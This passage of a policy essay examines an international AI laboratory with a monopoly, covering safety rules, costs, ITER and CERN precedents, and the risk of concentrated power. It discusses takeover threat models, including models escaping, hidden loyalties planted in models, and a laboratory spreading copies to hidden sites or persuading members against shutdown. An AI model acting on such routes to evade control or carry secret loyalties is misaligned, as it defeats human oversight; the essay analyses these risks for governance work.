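| Reporting | Staff report to leaders at fixed intervals, after set increases in computing power, and when a listed dangerous ability appears | Members would want the news at the same moment |
| Pauses | Technical staff can stop a training run, and work continues only with evidence of safety | A member could use its own staff to obstruct the work |
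| Board | Technical experts approve larger training runs and risky internal uses | Governments might appoint loyal officials instead |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks compliance and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Auditors would see many compartments, so spies would target them |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for stolen weights, threats of war or an internal coup | Some of the rivals might be members |
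| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries obey AI treaties | Fewer difficulties, since rival states have shared such work before |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI may do in developing AI | Members might disagree about the limits |

Her reporting system borrows from CRITIC, which American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would also let staff raise safety objections anonymously through a representative and require a review panel to resolve each case. MAGIC's threat of prison could keep staff silent, and these measures would partly offset that.

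The limit on automated research matters because people have to check the results. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI made development thirty times faster, reviewers might need thirty times as many working hours to keep up, so she would cap the acceleration. An international laboratory would need a cap even more, because every member would want its own experts to understand what they were approving.

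Safety and security can conflict, most clearly in Hastings-Woodhouse's rule on pauses. Junior technical staff could stop a training run immediately, much as Toyota workers can stop a production line. They might have to justify the stop within an hour, and the board would decide whether a long pause continued. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, and considers letting staff only request a pause. But if a model could escape within minutes, a request might take too long.

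In an international laboratory, a saboteur could be acting for a member government that wanted to delay the work while its own secret project caught up. MAGIC is meant to go slowly, so it could tolerate some false alarms about sabotage. Each one would do more harm to MacAskill's project, because delays would shorten the lead over outsiders that is supposed to give it time to be cautious.

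## Whether an intergovernmental laboratory could match private ones

The money and talent an exclusive laboratory needed would depend on how well its monopoly worked. If the ban held, the laboratory would only have to stay ahead of secret projects and of countries that had refused to sign. If it did not, because members failed to enforce it or because better algorithms let developers reach forbidden abilities without exceeding the limit, the laboratory would have to keep up with the best companies in the world.

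### If the ban holds

An international laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have ten times as many as a government that hid 10,000 to train models in secret. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, the laboratory's chips would cost about $3.1 billion. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware of that year's leading cluster at about the same price. Spread over four years, this comes to less than $1 billion a year. CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, so governments already fund a laboratory of this size.

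Even with ten times as many chips, the laboratory would lose most of its lead if a secret project made one discovery as valuable as the transformer design and kept it to itself.

Outpacing a large country outside the treaty would cost much more. Using Epoch AI's data on known clusters, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that China had computing power equal to 231,000 H100s in October 2025. Ten times as much would cost about $72 billion at the same price per H100, and China would keep adding chips.

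The laboratory would also have a deadline, even with no rival. Unless members kept lowering the limit, within a few years better methods would let companies reach today's frontier abilities without exceeding it. If the laboratory opened late, companies might already be able to do lawfully the work it was created to monopolise.

### If the ban leaks

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest American spenders on data centres, expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investment in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that they spent more than $210 billion of it between July and September.

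| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| The four companies' capital investment in 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| Anthropic's rent for xAI's Colossus data centre, at the monthly rate Leicht reports | $15 billion a year |
| European Union commitments to AI computing | More than €20 billion in total |
| CERN's budget | A little over 1 billion Swiss francs a year |
| Contributions to the ITER fusion reactor in 2013 | €296 million |

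These figures overstate what a laboratory would have to match. The companies' totals include warehouses, offices and the computers that answer customers' questions, and a laboratory with few customers could do without most of those. Investors may also lose patience. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its October results, and that Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the previous year. Even so, there is little sign of a general cut in spending. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

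Governments may find researchers' pay harder to accept than the price of chips, because a minister would have to defend paying one engineer more than the whole cabinet. In 2013 ITER had 515 staff and spent €72 million on employee benefits, an average of about €140,000 each. Leicht estimates that a government project would have to pay senior AI researchers $5 million to $8 million a year, roughly 27 to 43 times ITER's average at the 2013 exchange rate. A founding group of about seven people would each need a guaranteed package in the hundreds of millions of dollars. International organisations usually pay by grade, and no existing scale comes near these amounts.

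### ITER's missed dates

ITER is useful evidence because its seven members, which include the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, have kept working together through very bad periods in their relations. The reactor is also far behind schedule. When the project began in earnest in 2006, its members expected to finish in 2016. By 2014 the date had slipped to 2020 and the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion, according to a news item reposted by The Dragon's Tales (2014), a blog. A 2016 plan scheduled first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, for 2025. The current plan, from 2024, schedules the start of research for 2034.

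ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) reasonably defends the latest schedule change on the grounds that the 2025 test would have been brief and of little scientific value, whereas the machine that starts in 2034 will be much more complete. The delay is smaller for milestones that both plans share. Full magnetic energy moves from 2033 to 2036, and fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel intended for power stations, moves from 2035 to 2039. The start is still about 18 years later than originally scheduled.

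Nobody knows what the ITER fusion reactor has cost. Its members provide 84 per cent of their contributions as finished components and 16 per cent as cash, according to the slides *ITER Status of In-Kind Procurement* (2015). They credit one another with an agreed value for each component but do not report what they actually paid, which may be several times higher. TechSpot reports that the price rose from around $5 billion to over $22 billion. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the 2024 plan adds another €5 billion.

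ITER blames the pandemic, components that were harder to make than expected, poor quality control and optimistic planning. Tests in late 2021 found leaks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, and engineers traced them to cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep. They decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted out a section of the reactor that was already in place (Sözcü, *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, 2026).

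Any first reactor of its size would have had such problems. ITER's structure made them harder to fix, because each member buys components through its own agency and the central organisation has to fit them together. In December 2013 the director-general, Motojima (2013), told a fusion conference that he was asking the council for more authority, and called "Centralization of Construction Management" the key. An outside review from the same period recommended new leaders with experience of large projects, fewer senior managers, less bureaucracy and a realistic schedule. The council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014). Motojima's successor wrote in ITER's next annual report that the seven agencies were still responsible for procuring components.

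ITER's recent record is better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the new schedule. Its *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that the last section from Europe reached the site that autumn. A joint project can evidently improve after it is reorganised, but ITER took about a decade to do so.

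If the ban held, delays like ITER's would mainly postpone the benefits promised to members, although better algorithms would still limit how much time the laboratory had. If some developers evaded the ban, a laboratory that fell even one year behind them might never catch up.

### CERN, Intelsat and Airbus

CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008, about three years behind schedule. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets and stopped the machine for more than a year. In 2012 CERN's physicists announced that they had discovered the Higgs boson, the particle they had most wanted to find.

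CERN won partly because Congress cancelled its American rival, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993. The Texas collider would have reached almost three times the energy of CERN's, but about $2 billion had already been spent on it and cost estimates had kept rising. CERN's member states pay according to national income under a long-standing treaty, so no single parliament could easily cancel its collider. Similarly stable funding would help a laboratory that expected to spend years on safety research without a product.

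Intelsat was much faster. It launched a satellite within eight months of its founding and reached global coverage in under five years. The Americans had done much of the work beforehand. As Forethought explains, the United States could have built the system alone, and Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the international agreement existed. Comsat had also raised $200 million by selling shares, about $2 billion in today's money.

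Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium of French and German manufacturers with government backing, and Spanish and British companies joined later. Each partner built part of the aircraft, the French assembled them in Toulouse, and a central office sold them. Its first airliner entered service in 1974 and sold badly for several years, while governments covered the losses with loans. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. Divided work caused trouble even after the partners merged into one company. The A380 airliner ran almost two years late, largely because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used different versions of the same design software, so the wiring did not fit.

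Contributions in kind do not by themselves explain ITER's troubles. Universities and institutes around the world built large parts of the detectors for CERN's collider, and Airbus partners made wings and fuselages in different countries. But CERN paid for most of the collider in cash and managed the construction itself, Comsat could choose its suppliers, and Airbus partners who delivered late hurt their own sales. ITER's agencies, by contrast, answered to their own governments, and the central organisation could not simply switch suppliers.

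The successful projects also started with more expertise and facilities. CERN had forty years of experience and reused the 27-kilometre tunnel of its previous collider. Airbus drew on established aircraft makers. The British fusion scientist Steve Cowley said in 2014 that ITER had to create "a project, a design, a laboratory, and an institutional culture" all at once. Its reactor was also designed to have nearly ten times the volume of any before it. An AI laboratory built from nothing in a neutral country would start much as ITER did, while one that took over a working company would be closer to Intelsat.

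Four famous projects are too few to establish a general rule, and none of them faced rivals who improved their products every few months. Airbus took 33 years to overtake Boeing. This record is fairly encouraging for a laboratory protected by an effective ban on rivals, but it gives little reason to think that several governments working together could win an open race.

### The Oxford blueprint

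Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic. Their memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have strong AI talent and plenty of money but could not stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would not ban other developers, so it would have to compete with the leading companies from the start. The memo is therefore the best available argument that an intergovernmental laboratory could compete if a ban on its rivals failed.

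One paper argues that the cost of training is large but does not depend on how many people later use the model, so countries that share it can each get a frontier model for a fraction of the price. It projects the cost of the leading training run by starting from $480 million in 2025 and multiplying by 2.4 each year, the historical rate. It projects the cost of the leading cluster the same way, multiplying by 1.9 each year.

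| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A group of rich countries could easily afford these sums. But the figures cover one run and one cluster, leave out salaries, and rest on a method that the memo says has significant limitations. The memo also notes that Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, and that Belfield put the cost of clusters at $10 billion to $100 billion by 2028.

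For computing power, the partnership would rely partly on five "gigafactories" that the European Union plans to open by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in known clusters, compared with more than a million in the United States. The new chips would be a large improvement, but American companies would supply most of them and would keep building clusters at home.

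Abecassis and colleagues are hopeful about talent because 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because citations favour older academic work and many people who grew up in Canada or France have settled in California. Abecassis and colleagues also say that Meta has struggled, despite its abundant computers and data, partly because it has too few leading researchers. This suggests that a government could spend a great deal and still fail to match private laboratories.

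The partnership would bet on new methods and on reliability, which hospitals and banks might pay for, rather than try to match American spending. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models came fairly close to the best ones for less money. They add that the project would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because it would bring researchers home and leave members with useful data and infrastructure. That is a sensible argument for a European research programme. But if companies were breaking the ban, an exclusive laboratory would have to stay ahead of them, because otherwise it could not control how the most dangerous systems were developed.

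### Leicht's half a trillion dollars

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a coalition of democracies without the United States would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Benefits to voters and industries that might oppose the project | $80 billion |
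| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting and taking over computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

These are Leicht's order-of-magnitude guesses, and some are loose. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at $5 million to $8 million each a year, they would cost $3 billion to $4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this would barely change the total. His computing bill is about fourteen times the cost of the largest cluster in the blueprint, mainly because he counts computers for experiments and AI agents as well as the final training run. He considers the low published costs of Chinese models misleading for the same reason.

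He thinks the coalition could pay but won't. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, he said that probably no treasury would happily buy its share of such a speculative project. According to Reed, who interviewed him, he expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, a negotiation as long as the two years Intelsat's founders took would add about $400 billion.

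Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that middle powers can't match American spending "dollar for dollar" and recommends that they concentrate on regulated uses where security and control matter more than cost. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, would rather middle powers compete to adopt AI well. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, accepts most of Leicht's reasoning but would first have a coalition of middle powers pool its control of chipmaking machines, memory chips and energy to bargain for access to American models. If that failed, the coalition could build its own models, though guywj warns that even a fully funded project might not produce a frontier model.

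Much of the difficulty in Leicht's plan comes from American opposition. His coalition would have to buy American chips for a project that Washington might want to stop, and he proposes that it respond by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. An exclusive laboratory that included the United States would avoid that conflict and could use existing data centres. It would still need an enormous budget if companies evaded the ban, because it would be competing with companies that the United States, its most powerful member, was failing to restrain.

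### Hiring the companies or their staff

The laboratory could pay AI companies to build its models, as Comsat paid manufacturers to build Intelsat's satellites. This would be the fastest way to start, because the engineers, software and working practices would already be in place. Governments would set the goals and hold the weights. Contractors could also pay their staff market salaries, free of any public pay scale, although the member governments would still see the cost.

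Contracts for AI models are much harder to write than contracts for satellites. A customer can specify a satellite's orbit and the number of calls it must carry, but nobody can predict exactly which abilities a training run will produce. The laboratory would need its own experts to judge the finished model, and they would have to be good enough for the contractor to want to hire them.

Competition between contractors would also be hard to maintain under an effective ban. Satellite makers that lost an Intelsat contract could sell to armies and other customers, but an AI company that lost the laboratory's contract would have no lawful use for its frontier team. By the next contract, there might be only one bidder. The laboratory could pay two companies to stay in business, at considerable cost, and prevent a race between them by rewarding safety rather than speed. If the ban were not fully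 enforced, contractors could put their best people on their own products.

An intergovernmental laboratory could also absorb the companies. Leicht proposes buying the better parts of the AI sector in the coalition's countries, breaking up their existing structures and putting the combined staff under a few respected scientists. The project would be run like a private company, and a senior official for each government would handle its relations with the project so that ministers did not interfere in technical decisions. This is close to what ITER lacked, but choosing the scientists could still be difficult because each government would probably have its own candidate.

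Leicht wants most of the engineers to come from American laboratories, partly because they would bring their employers' methods. He calls this a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage and expects it to become less effective as companies compartmentalize their work. An exclusive laboratory would not need to acquire methods this way if its members required companies to hand them over when the ban began, but nobody could require the researchers to join.

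A legal monopoly on advanced AI should help the laboratory recruit, but only while the ban holds. Researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced systems would have one place to go, and companies could no longer offer them shares in the next frontier model. CERN's collider attracts thousands of physicists from universities around the world, mostly on ordinary academic pay, because nothing else like it exists. AI researchers, however, would still have well-paid legal jobs building narrow tools, working in finance or running existing models. Secrecy rules would put some of them off, and a few might move to a country outside the treaty. If companies were still training forbidden models, the laboratory would have to pay close to full market salaries.

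### Using AI systems as researchers

Leicht expects that in 2027 most of the workers at a frontier developer will be AI agents, which write and run code while people choose which ideas to pursue. A laboratory that could use enough of them would need fewer expensive recruits, and computing power would matter more than staff.

New entrants need other developers' AI agents until they have built their own. Leicht notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for developing rival ones. He proposes spending $3 billion on foreign AI agents in the first eighteen months. An exclusive laboratory with the United States as a member could avoid the access problem, since the treaty could require companies to license their existing models to it.

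If companies evaded the ban and built better models than the laboratory, any advantage it gained from AI agents would not last. The companies' agents would also be better and would help them build the next models sooner, so the laboratory would fall further behind. Even if the ban worked, agents would help secret projects too. Projects with hidden chips now have trouble finding enough skilled people, and a downloaded model that could do those people's work would remove one of the main obstacles. The laboratory would then have to rely on having more chips.

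Using agents also conflicts with the laboratory's purpose. A laboratory that kept to a limit on automated research, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would be slower than an unregulated company. That is acceptable while no such company exists, but the laboratory's director would come under great pressure to lift the limit once one appeared.

Founders who planned only for a working ban would have trouble adjusting if it failed. Leicht estimates that a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a laboratory with $3 billion worth of chips could not expand quickly enough to catch a company that had pulled ahead. Members could avoid this delay by giving the laboratory a standing right to take over the largest data centres on their territory in an emergency. But the laboratory would also need people who had recently trained very large models, and after several years of a successful ban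 there might be few of them outside its own staff.

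## The danger of concentrated power

If the ban held for several years, most of the people who knew how to train very large models would work for the laboratory, and nobody outside could lawfully match its systems. That advantage would allow it to go slowly, but it also leads to the most serious objection to the idea:

1. A laboratory with a legal monopoly could build AI far more capable than anyone else's.
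2. With a large enough advantage, it could overpower every state.
3. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI that did their jobs would remove this check.
4. Whoever controlled the laboratory, lawfully or by force, could therefore rule without anyone's consent.

The objection concerns a controller who would no longer depend on anyone, whereas a member that captures an organisation through money or appointments still depends on the other members.

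### How capable the AI would have to be

Overpowering every state would take superintelligence or something close to it. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe how a project might gain that power after an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. They assume that developers can make AI follow instructions reliably. Someone must then decide what the AI should do when its written rules are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the explosion were large enough, the board could use its AI to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The board might choose to share power, but nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative. They think the outcome depends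 on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts and how little the project needs outside suppliers.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the growth pattern also determines whether a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another. If the ability of both doubles every twelve months, the leader always has about 1.4 times its rival's ability. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader has about five times its rival's ability by the end of its fourth doubling. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred, because whoever makes it could find the next improvements before anyone else.

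An exclusive laboratory could pull ahead because its rivals would have to stop at the legal limit. But even a fivefold lead in ability would not by itself let it defeat a nuclear-armed country. The laboratory would also need factories, robots and weapons, which take time to build and are hard to hide.

A president or general who wanted to seize a country without human cooperation would need only AI good enough to replace its soldiers, police and officials, even if other countries had equally good systems. Replacing these people with machines that followed orders would remove the possibility that they refuse to take part. In August 1991, plotters in Moscow put tanks on the streets, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

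In a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three risks. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could hide a loyalty in a model, which might then pass it on to models it helps build. A few people could have sole access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking and military planning.

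An exclusive laboratory would by design have sole access to the strongest systems, which is hard to reconcile with Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that several independent bodies have access. Hidden loyalties would also be harder to find, because no outside auditor would have an equally capable model to help with the search. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, in Forethought's note on the project's design, the AI's rules should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person, but somebody would still have to check that the finished model obeyed them.

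Staff can act as a check on a laboratory's leaders, as happened on a small scale at OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, most of the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The threat worked because OpenAI could not run without its employees. A laboratory whose AI systems did most of the research could let its staff leave, so the same threat would have less force.

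### Buterin's case against MAGIC

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) directed this objection at MAGIC, writing that a consortium that succeeded in creating superintelligence would have "a natural path to becoming a de-facto minimal world government". He fears that plans of this kind could reduce the risk of extinction but raise the risk of a permanent totalitarian state. He also doubts that people trust any institution enough to give it such power.

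Buterin's evidence for that doubt is nine polls of his Twitter followers. Each offered a choice between letting one named body, such as a company, government or multinational organisation, monopolise AI with a ten-year head start and delaying AI by ten years for everyone. A majority chose the delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the nine polls. Import AI (2023), a newsletter, called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal". They were small, and Buterin's followers probably distrust central authority more than most people do. The polls also left out the two options that matter most here, which are continuing the present race and creating a monopoly that itself delays AI, as MAGIC is supposed to do.

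Buterin is nearly as sceptical of the usual alternative, in which many companies build many AIs and none grows much stronger than the rest. Ethereum depends on a similar balance, since its designers want no single program to run more than half of the network. The share run by the largest program, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. He notes that many markets become natural monopolies, and expects a balance between self-improving AIs to be even less stable. People could not restore that balance once the AIs were stronger than them.

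He suggests that banning the most advanced research outright might be more popular than a monopoly, especially if the law also required developers to publish the models it still allowed. This proposal is close to MIRI's halt, except that MIRI would restrict research on better methods. In the longer run, he hopes for technologies that favour defence, such as better vaccines and more secure computers, and for tools that enhance human thinking rather than replace it.

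Others who worry about concentration are also unsure it can be avoided. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the danger of a single project reaching advanced AI first, concedes that such a project may be inevitable or even the best option. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but calls this judgement very uncertain. It recommends work on making either outcome go better.

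### If someone would hold the power anyway

Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that power will concentrate whatever governments do, so the choice is who holds it. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its government has far more force, can watch it and can take it over. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can act. But MacAskill and Hadshar expect private development to end in a national project, set up hastily and without other countries.

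Whether the reply works depends on the same uncertain facts as the objection. If an intelligence explosion is coming, some project will probably end up far ahead, and an international one may be the least bad. If progress stays gradual, competitors will keep catching up, and a legal monopoly would concentrate power that would otherwise be spread among them.

Whether a monopoly is worth the risk also depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose a monopoly halves the chance of humanity losing control of AI but adds five percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny. Someone who puts the chance of losing control under competition at 40 per cent would see it fall by 20 points, and might accept the trade. Someone who puts it at 6 per cent would see it fall by only 3 points, and should refuse if they think the two outcomes equally bad. Since both sides fear tyranny, much of the disagreement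 between advocates of MAGIC and their critics may come from different estimates of the risk of losing control.

### Members as checks on one another

A coalition might be safer than one country because several leaders would have to conspire to take over the project. In a simple model by MacAskill and Hadshar, the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If *n* leaders must act together, the chance that all of them want to rule as autocrats is 0.2 to the power *n*, or 0.16 per cent for four.

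The calculation treats the leaders as independent, although democracies can turn authoritarian together, as several did between the world wars. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of such a period, in which each leader has an 80 per cent chance of turning authoritarian, and that the chance is lower at other times, so that each leader's overall chance is still 20 per cent. The chance that all four turn authoritarian is then about 2.1 per cent, which is thirteen times the chance if they were independent but still far below the 20 per cent chance for a single leader.

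The number of actors who would have to work together to seize power matters more. Under MacAskill's voting rules, six of the nine founders would have to agree to a major decision, but the United States could make every ordinary decision alone. He also argues that the median democratic leader is unlikely to want autocracy. That is a good argument where each country has one vote, but the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so the median vote would always be American. One actor would also be enough to seize the American data centres, and a single employee could plant a secret loyalty in the model.

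A coalition faces weaker outside checks than a national project. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that this would be harder to do to a consortium with more military power, fewer adversaries and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Sharing the project among several countries makes it harder for one leader to take it over, but it also makes the project more likely to end up governing everyone else.

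Democratic members might govern outsiders badly even if none of their leaders wanted to be a dictator. Britain and the Netherlands had elected parliaments while they ruled India and Indonesia. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore give non-members credible reassurances about their sovereignty as well as a share of the benefits. But a reassurance is credible only if somebody could still enforce it after the project had become the strongest power in the world.

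MacAskill and Hadshar give three reasons for leaving most countries out. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and fear that pressing for one could lead it to go ahead alone. They also think wider membership might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. They report a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. The survey did not include China or Russia, the non-member countries whose governments worry them most.

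Their third reason is that widening the project from one ruler to a hundred million people increases the number represented a hundred-million-fold, while widening it from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. By this measure, going from one ruler to a committee of a hundred would be a greater gain than going from the coalition to all of humanity, a conclusion few of the people left out would accept.

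### Limiting the mandate to safe designs

Hausenloy and colleagues would let MAGIC build only systems it could prove safe. If no design passed, the laboratory would have nothing more powerful than the models already in private hands, so there would be little to seize. The rule protects less if a design passes, because a usurper would want a system that reliably obeys its operators. This is why MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario begins by assuming that alignment works.

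Limiting what GUARD's AI systems can do would help more than proving that they obey. ControlAI's ban on superintelligence would apply to GUARD for twenty years. If GUARD complied, it would probably never be able to defeat every state, but it could still build systems useful in a coup.

A note in Forethought's series proposes a different limit. An international project would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and would promote helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. If outsiders could build systems that were strong in the helpful abilities, the gap between them and the project would be smaller. The note's author is not sure that developers can separate the helpful abilities from the dangerous ones. Any treaty limit would also last only as long as the members wanted it or somebody could enforce it.

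### Keeping the power to switch it off

Founders with kill switches could respond if one member seized the project. A "multi-sovereign" scheme would go further than MacAskill's plan. An international body would concentrate most advanced computing power in a few monitored sites, and the member states could halt it without its consent in two ways. A minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch the computers off together. If that failed, any state with suitable weapons could destroy the data centres, which the founders would build far from cities for that reason.

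The low threshold for a shutdown makes the body hard to capture. Suppose there are nine members and any three can stop the computers. A group that had taken control would need seven members on its side to prevent a shutdown. If stopping the computers took five members, the group would need only five.

The same rule makes deadlock more likely. If each of the nine had an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting to stop a given project, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that three or more wanted to stop it, but only a 2 per cent chance that five or more did. A cautious laboratory could tolerate many halts, but members might also threaten one to win trade concessions. But once hospitals, banks and power grids ran on the laboratory's models, a shutdown would hurt the countries that ordered it, so they might hesitate even in a real emergency.

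Military strikes are far more dangerous. A host with nuclear weapons might treat the bombing of a data centre as the start of a war. The attacker would have to decide on incomplete evidence, perhaps a few intelligence reports about a model it could not examine, while under pressure to act before the AI became too strong to stop. This check would also be unequal, since the United States, China and Russia could destroy a defended site on another continent but Kenya or New Zealand could not.

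The scheme also conflicts with keeping the laboratory secure, because armed defences against thieves and outside attackers would make a legitimate strike by members harder. Both methods of halting the laboratory could fail if it spread copies of its models to many hidden sites or persuaded members that a shutdown was unnecessary. Both work best in the early years, before the laboratory has the power they are meant to restrain.

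### Ending the monopoly

States might accept a temporary monopoly more readily than a permanent one, but few proposals explain how it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied a closely related problem, how to relax a treaty that caps training compute. He assumed that China and the NATO members had signed but some weaker countries had not. He reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most only explain how an unhappy member may leave.

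Finke grades seven ways of relaxing the cap against four standards. Accuracy is how well the condition for relaxing the cap tracks whether the danger has passed. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell when the condition has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom members keep, and precedent is how well similar clauses have worked. He ranks accuracy first and precedent last.

| What would relax the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
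|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing written in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
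| Conditions that members write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

He points out that a global project "could become a powerful entity in comparison to a single signatory state". Creating one would therefore be an unusual aim for any government, and members that made its creation a condition of relaxing the cap might wait a long time. If the condition also required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing.

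Finke recommends a five-year agreement. At the start, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If they could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months, so that members could respond in time if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

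A monopoly would be harder to undo than a cap on training, which can simply be raised. If the ban on other developers expired, the laboratory would lose its legal privilege but could keep most of its power, because it would still have its models, computers and staff, and other developers would be years behind. Member countries could break it up by giving each country a copy of the weights and some of the researchers, but that would spread the systems they had created the laboratory to contain. If they published everything, the weights would reach criminals too.

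The rule for what happens if members can't agree by the deadline therefore matters more than the date. If the old rules continue, whoever benefits from them has no reason to compromise. If the ban ends, companies and states will prepare to start racing on that day, a problem Finke also sees with fixed dates. The treaty could instead keep the ban but suspend the laboratory's own permission to train new models until members renewed it. This would give the laboratory's strongest members a reason to bargain, as long as the others could enforce the halt.

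MacAskill's draft has no provision for what happens if the talks on permanent arrangements miss its deadline. The five-year period after AGI would also start late, because his definition of AGI is so demanding. A project could have systems capable of designing weapons or running a police state before that period began, if human plumbers were still cheaper than robots.

He and Hadshar defend temporary rules because they think people will design a better world government after more thought and with AGI's help. But that AGI would belong to the project, and the people with the most influence over its advice might be those with the most to lose from a new settlement. He and Hadshar would also fix each country's share of votes, because a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens or using artificial wombs. They concede that fixed votes might eventually represent people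 very unequally. One reader of their note objected that factions within a democracy could use the same method to win national elections and so control that country's fixed share.

Another note in Forethought's series proposes that, once AI crosses agreed thresholds, the United States pause frontier development for one month and convene other countries to draft treaties on the intelligence explosion. By comparison, Intelsat's members took 27 months to agree on permanent rules for satellites.

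### Four arrangements compared

The danger of the laboratory depends on what would exist without it.

| Who builds the most advanced AI | Who might seize power with it | Who could resist them |
|---|---|---|
| Private rivals | A company's head, or a government that takes over the company | Other companies, the courts and the company's own government |
| One national project | The leader of that country | Its legislature, courts and voters, and rival states |
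| A coalition | The strongest member, or several members together | The other members, and outsiders to a lesser extent |
| A universal body | Its directors, or a bloc of members | The other members |

If AI improves gradually, competing private companies are probably the least dangerous of the four, because customers can change suppliers, governments can regulate companies, and no company stays far ahead for long. They would be much less safe in an intelligence explosion. One company might pull far ahead of the others, or its government might take it over in a panic, creating a national project without the safeguards that negotiation might have added.

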